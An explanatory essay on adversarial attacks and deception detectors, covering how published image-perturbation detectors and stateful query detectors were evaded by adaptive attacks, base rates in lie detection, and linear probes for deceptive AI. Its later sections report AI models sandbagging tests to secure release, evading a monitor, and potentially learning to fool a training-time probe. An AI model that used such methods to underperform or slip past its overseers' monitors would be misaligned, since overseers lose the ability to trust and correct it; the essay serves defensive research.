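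Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model stores every input and gives no classification for any it has seen before. The attacker then has to find a new misclassified input each time, so the error rate stays at or below *r*. He doesn't suggest using this in practice. An email filter built this way would fail to classify a legitimate newsletter sent to many people, and an attacker could get around it by making each copy of a malicious email slightly different. An attacker with white-box access could also find 10,000 different misclassified inputs in advance.

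Retraining the model often is more practical. The formula above also applies between updates if *m* is the number of inputs the attacker can submit in that time. With *r* = 2%, an update after every 100 inputs would reduce the error rate from 99.5% to about 50%. This assumes each update fixes the mistake and doesn't create another that is easier to find. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an old attack may still work on the new version.

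Goodfellow notes that frequent updates are risky because training is unreliable and can ruin a working model, which is why engineers usually test a model and then freeze it. Retraining also gives the attacker a chance to poison the model if the new training data include the attacker's messages. Goodfellow suggests that a model could request the correct labels for suspicious inputs before learning from them. He also expects that defenders who keep changing their models will need rate limits, so that attackers can't find mistakes faster than the updates remove them. His article presents no experiments, and he calls it a set of ideas for research.

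### Abstention and human review

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. Abstaining lowers *r* if many of the cases it declines would have been mistakes. But as Goodfellow points out, an attacker needs only one input that the model gets wrong with confidence, and can then reuse it. KataGo usually stayed confident until just before the ring attack succeeded, so if it had asked for help when uncertain, it would usually have asked too late.

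How well abstention works also depends on what happens to the uncertain inputs. A spam filter can treat uncertain messages as spam while under attack, because the spammer gains nothing from that. A bank can't block every uncertain payment without losing customers, so it may have employees check them. Suppose the model abstains on 0.5% of a million payments a day. At three minutes each, the 5,000 checks take 250 hours, or the working day of about 31 people. An attacker who sends another 5,000 uncertain payments can double the workload. The reviewers may then rush, or the bank may set the model to abstain less often.

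Human review is most useful when the reviewer can get information that wasn't in the model's input, for example by phoning the cardholder. A reviewer who sees only the same altered data may make the same mistake as the model.

### Facts that are costly to fake

Attackers can change some facts about themselves much more easily than others. In the Nairobi experiment, people could easily send more texts but hardly changed the average length of their calls. A decision based on facts that are harder to change is safer even if everyone knows the rule, because knowing which facts count doesn't make them easier to change.

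Suppose each attempt to fool a system costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *r*. The first success then costs *c*/*r* on average, so the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. If *r* is 1 in 1,000 and a success is worth $500, a cost of more than 50 cents per attempt makes the attack unprofitable. But if the attacker can use the successful input 1,000 times, that input is worth $500,000, and each attempt would have to cost more than $500. Making attempts expensive therefore works much better if the defender also prevents reuse.

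Goodfellow gives the example of a guarded building with face recognition at the entrance. An attacker wearing specially patterned glasses to fool the system risks arrest at every attempt, so a defence may deter them even if its success rate is fairly low. But if the building uses a commercial system, the attacker can buy a copy, test glasses at home until a pair works, and risk arrest only once.

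He also suggests that cryptographic signatures may be more useful than programs that look for signs of forgery in images and videos. A camera could sign each photograph with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature. A forger would then have to steal the key or trick the camera, because better image generation would not help forge the signature. The signature would prove only that the photograph came from the camera, so a signed picture of a staged scene could still mislead people.

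The best facts for a model to use are hard to fake but easy for honest people to provide. A lender could ask for a bank's signed record of two years of loan repayments, which reliable borrowers would only have to request. Unless they forged the signature or found a dishonest bank, other applicants would have to repay loans for two years, and by then many of them might be reliable enough for the new loan.

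## Can a system tell that it is being deceived?

A defender who can't make a model predict correctly on every altered input might still recognise such inputs and refuse to answer them. A deception detector flags inputs or statements produced to mislead. Some detectors examine one image at a time, while others examine a stream of queries, a person under questioning or the internal state of a language model. Every detector is itself a predictor with a decision boundary, so an opponent can try to evade it too.

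### Detecting altered images

Many researchers expected detection to be easier than classification, since a detector doesn't have to work out what an altered image originally showed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who didn't know there was a detector, attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector's parameters, and attackers who knew everything.

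Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One examined the inner layers of the classifier and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, but it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. None withstood an attacker who knew everything about the system. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

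An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier at the same time. Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the two as one classifier with an extra class for "altered". The extra class's score is (*d* + 1)*m*, where *m* is the classifier's highest score and *d* is the detector's score, which is positive for images it flags. If *m* is 8 and *d* is 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 12, and the detector rejects the image. If *d* is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and the detector accepts the image. The attacker can then use ordinary gradient steps to make the desired class score higher than all the others, including the extra one.

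| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on altered digits (MNIST) | Caught 98% of the time | Always gets through, with changes about 13% larger |
| Network that examines inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81% of the time | Gets through, with changes about 34% larger |
| Random switching-off of neurons (CIFAR-10) | Caught 95% of the time | Gets through, with changes about five times larger |

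Even the larger changes to CIFAR-10 images were too small to notice. The detector in the last row runs the classifier many times with different neurons switched off and flags the image if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, as it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then searched for changes that fooled many of the randomized versions of the classifier at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

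Another detector worked only because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, which leaves the pixels at the edges nearly always exactly zero. Existing attacks changed those pixels slightly, and the method detected the change. It found no such difference on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could evade it on MNIST by leaving the edges alone. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors on several data sets and reporting how many attacks each one catches when it flags only 1% of ordinary images.

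### A good detector would also be a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a sufficiently robust detector could turn it into a robust classifier. Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image up to a distance *ε* if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within *ε*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier works as follows:

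1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within a distance of *ε*/2 for one that it accepts, and return that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original by at most *ε*/2. The search in step 2 will always find something, because the original is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted version it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so its label must be correct. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every version within *ε*/2 of the original.

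The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result won't be a valid codeword. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest codeword.

The classifier is far too slow to use. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and trying just three settings for each would take more than 10<sup>1,465</sup> checks. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so Tramèr proposes using the theorem to check claims about detectors. If a new detector implies a slow classifier much more robust than any known one, either the detector is an unrecognised breakthrough or its test was too weak.

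He applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best available at the time. Some examples:

| Data set and budget for the detector | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 per value | At least 76% | 30% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length of 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
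| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | At least 66% | 79% |

Only the last of these claims is plausible by this standard. The MNIST claim can't be right, because 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace one digit with another. According to Tramèr, most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

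The theorem doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether a slow classifier can achieve robustness that a fast one can't. He doubts it, because the best robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. Results for defences with proven robustness also fit his view. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

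Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to *ε*/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to *ε*, by rejecting any input within *ε*/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. A classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector with at least 75% robust accuracy at 16/255, though the detector might also reject or misjudge a quarter of ordinary images. Allowing a model to reject inputs can therefore double the perturbation size it withstands, but it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. The theorem requires a true distance metric, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a patch on part of an image.

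### Detecting suspicious queries

The owner of a deployed model can also look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. Black-box attacks that estimate a gradient or follow the decision boundary send thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which few honest customers do.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each account's queries for a limited time. For every new query, it finds the 50 most similar stored ones and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. Before measuring distance, the detector reduces each image to 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to produce nearly the same numbers when someone shifts or brightens the picture. Comparing pixels directly would be too easy to evade, because adding 0.05 to all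 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by a distance of 2.77 while leaving it recognizable as the same picture. Storing only the 256 numbers also saves space, and the service doesn't have to keep customers' actual pictures.

One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, close to the maximum if the service clears its query history after each detection. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed hundreds of accounts for the first and thousands for the second. This is a serious obstacle if each account requires a new credit card, but not if a script can open accounts for free.

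Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore stored the queries from all accounts together and rejected suspicious ones without closing any accounts. Their detector gives each image a fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
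3. Combine each run with a secret random value and convert it to a number with a one-way hash, a function whose output looks random and is infeasible to reverse.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers.

The service rejects an image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces about a third of one number in the fingerprint. To avoid rejection, an attacker would have to alter roughly half of the runs, and can't calculate which runs matter without the secret value.

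Li and colleagues tested their detector with five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, though one slow method took up to 48 on average. When suspicious queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The service would clear its stored fingerprints about once a day, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next reset, but even the fastest attack would then have taken about three years. In the same tests, the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of attackers who kept going succeeded.

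Both detectors had false positive rates of about 0.1% or less on standard image datasets. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would wrongly reject about 1,000 of them. Closing an account at the first alarm does much more harm than rejecting a single query. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 honest queries has a 63% chance of losing the account.

Real customers may also send images that are more alike than those in a test collection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, which causes false alarms when a detector compares queries one pair at a time. A security camera that submits a picture of the same empty corridor every few seconds would look much like an attacker. Raising the similarity required for an alarm would reduce these false alarms but let more attack queries through. *Theoretically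 Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

The early results did not hold up. Li and colleagues' detector had caught all the successful attacks in their tests, even when attackers rotated images, added noise or took larger steps. But in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that adapted to the detector's reactions. Against four of these defences, including both described above, the success rate of the best attacks rose from nearly 0% to almost 100% with a practical number of queries. The attacks worked while the detectors were running because each rejection gave the attacker information about what the detector counted as similar.

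Newer proposals use longer patterns. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses the order of the model's answers, since an attacker's queries tend to produce scores that are related over time. Its tests include attacks designed to evade detection, but Li and colleagues also ran such tests, so attacks by outsiders would be more convincing.

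Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss attackers who don't need to query the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who develops an altered image on a substitute model leaves no suspicious query history. They suggest combining their detector with a defence against such transfer attacks.

### Detecting lies told by people

A polygraph records physical signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, when the people tested are not trained to beat them. It was much more critical of using polygraphs to screen employees for spies, mainly because spies are rare.

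The arithmetic is the same for any detector. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 lies, and a test catches 90% of liars and clears 95% of honest people. Out of 100,000 people:

- 100 lie, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the test wrongly flags 5%, or 4,995.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. In general, if a share *π* of people lie, the test catches a share *s* of liars, and it flags a share *f* of honest people, the share of alarms that are right is

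*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

The same test can be nearly useless for screening and quite informative about a suspect:

| Share of people who lie | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

For half of the alarms to be right when 1 person in 1,000 lies, the test would have to flag only about 0.09% of honest people instead of 5%. A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first. Of the 5,085 people flagged, it would flag 81 liars and about 250 honest people again, so 24% of those who failed twice would be liars. But someone who failed the first test because they sweat under questioning will probably fail the second for the same reason.

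The National Research Council gave a similar example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Requiring stronger evidence to flag someone could reduce the false alarms to about 40, but eight spies would then pass.

These calculations assume the test's accuracy is known, but it is difficult to measure. In a laboratory, researchers can tell some participants to lie, so they know who did, but a volunteer has much less to lose than a suspect. In criminal cases, investigators often learn the truth from a confession. A suspect who fails a polygraph is more likely to face pressure to confess, while a liar who passes may never be caught. Studies that rely on confessions can therefore overstate the test's accuracy.

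Software that analyses what people write avoids the examiner's influence but not the other problems. In a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained on true and false statements about people's weekend plans judged about two-thirds of them correctly. People do only slightly better than chance at such tasks. If the program misjudged a third of liars and a third of honest people, and 1 person in 1,000 lied, only about 1 in 500 of the people it flagged would be lying. Its accuracy on weekend plans is also weak evidence of how well it would do on insurance claims, especially once claimants could run drafts through the same program.

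### Detecting deception by AI models

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A language model that says something false by mistake is not deceiving anyone. A model might, however, deliberately do badly on a test because it expects a better result to prevent its release. A model that did this well would be hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour alone, so researchers have tried to detect deception by looking inside the model.

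While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. To train one, researchers collect activations from responses labelled honest or deceptive, then typically fit a logistic regression so that deceptive responses get a high probability and honest ones a low one.

Suppose there are only two activations, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, with averages of (1, 2) in honest responses and (3, 1) in deceptive ones. A simple probe could use the difference between the averages, (2, −1), as its weights and put the boundary halfway between the two averages, which gives the score 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub> − 2.5. A new response with activations (2.8, 1.2) scores 1.9, so the probe flags it as deceptive. One with (1.2, 1.8) scores −1.9 and passes. Real models have thousands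 of activations per layer, and a response contains many tokens, so researchers also have to choose a layer and a way to combine the tokens' scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes for deception in 2025. In one test scenario, a language model acting as a trading program receives a tip and might trade on it, which company policy forbids. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. Parrack and colleagues used the same scenario, and Kretschmar and colleagues built a wider set of situations in which models might lie.

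A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be deception. If most of the deceptive examples are dramatic stories and the honest ones are ordinary questions, the probe may detect drama, much as the MNIST detector detected edge pixels. The only way to find out is to test the probe on examples whose labels are certainly right. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, for three reasons.

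Deceptive behaviour may be just a learned reaction, more like an opossum playing dead by instinct than a poker player bluffing because of what an opponent will believe. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical terms. Its text would look the same whether it had planned to fool the monitor or had only acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

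Models may also treat a test as fiction. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a passage from a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but Gemini may have been doing something closer to acting, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. This is only indirect evidence, since the question itself may have made the model notice that the scenario was artificial.

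Finally, a prompt can change what the model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept saying so under most questioning. If it believed the prompt, it was wrong about its identity but not lying. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which suggests that the model was not just following instructions.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by labeling examples according to the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But every example labeled deceptive would then contain an open statement of intent, so a probe could do well just by detecting such statements. Deceptive examples without one would be labeled "honest". Researchers could instead try to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose.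 Such examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues argue that a high score on the present benchmarks can't establish that a probe trained on role-play would also detect strategic deception. They accept that it might, and that even a weak detector could be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely. Their argument seems right, and it applies equally to a low score, because a probe that ignores role-play may be correct to do so.

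When deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false, as in screening for rare spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 90% of these and flags 1% of honest responses would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone would then have to check all the alarms, with no obvious way to confirm which were correct.

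### Labels, rarity and practice

The four kinds of detector differ most in how well anyone can measure their accuracy:

| What the detector looks for | How researchers know the right answer | How common deception is | How an opponent can test the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | They make the alterations themselves | Usually rare and unmeasured | With a copy, or by sending queries and watching for rejections |
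| Attack queries | They run the attacks themselves | Usually rare and unmeasured | By sending queries and watching for rejections |
| Lies by people | They instruct volunteers to lie, or rely on confessions | From very rare in screening to common among suspects | By practising, or with a copy of the software |
| Deception by AI models | They infer it from behaviour or written reasoning | Unknown | Only if the probe's results affect the model |

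Labels that are known to be correct are an advantage, but they come from attacks that researchers already know about. Detectors of altered images had such labels and still failed against new attacks. With AI models, researchers may not even be able to tell whether a detector has failed.

The avoider argument doesn't apply to any of the four, because the detector's report doesn't change whether something is a lie. The opponent has to change the evidence instead, and knowing the detector's verdict helps them do that. A job applicant who takes one polygraph test learns little about its threshold, but a program that sends 10,000 queries and immediately sees whether each is accepted or rejected can learn a great deal.

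A service can hide some of this feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing a suspicious account, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. But until the account is closed, the attacker keeps getting answers from the model.

A language model normally has no way to query a probe that monitors it. That changes if its developers reward it during training for responses the probe doesn't flag. The model may then become more honest, but it could also learn to produce deceptive responses whose activations the probe classifies as honest. The probe would rarely raise an alarm in either case, so the developers would need a separate test that wasn't used in training to tell which had happened.
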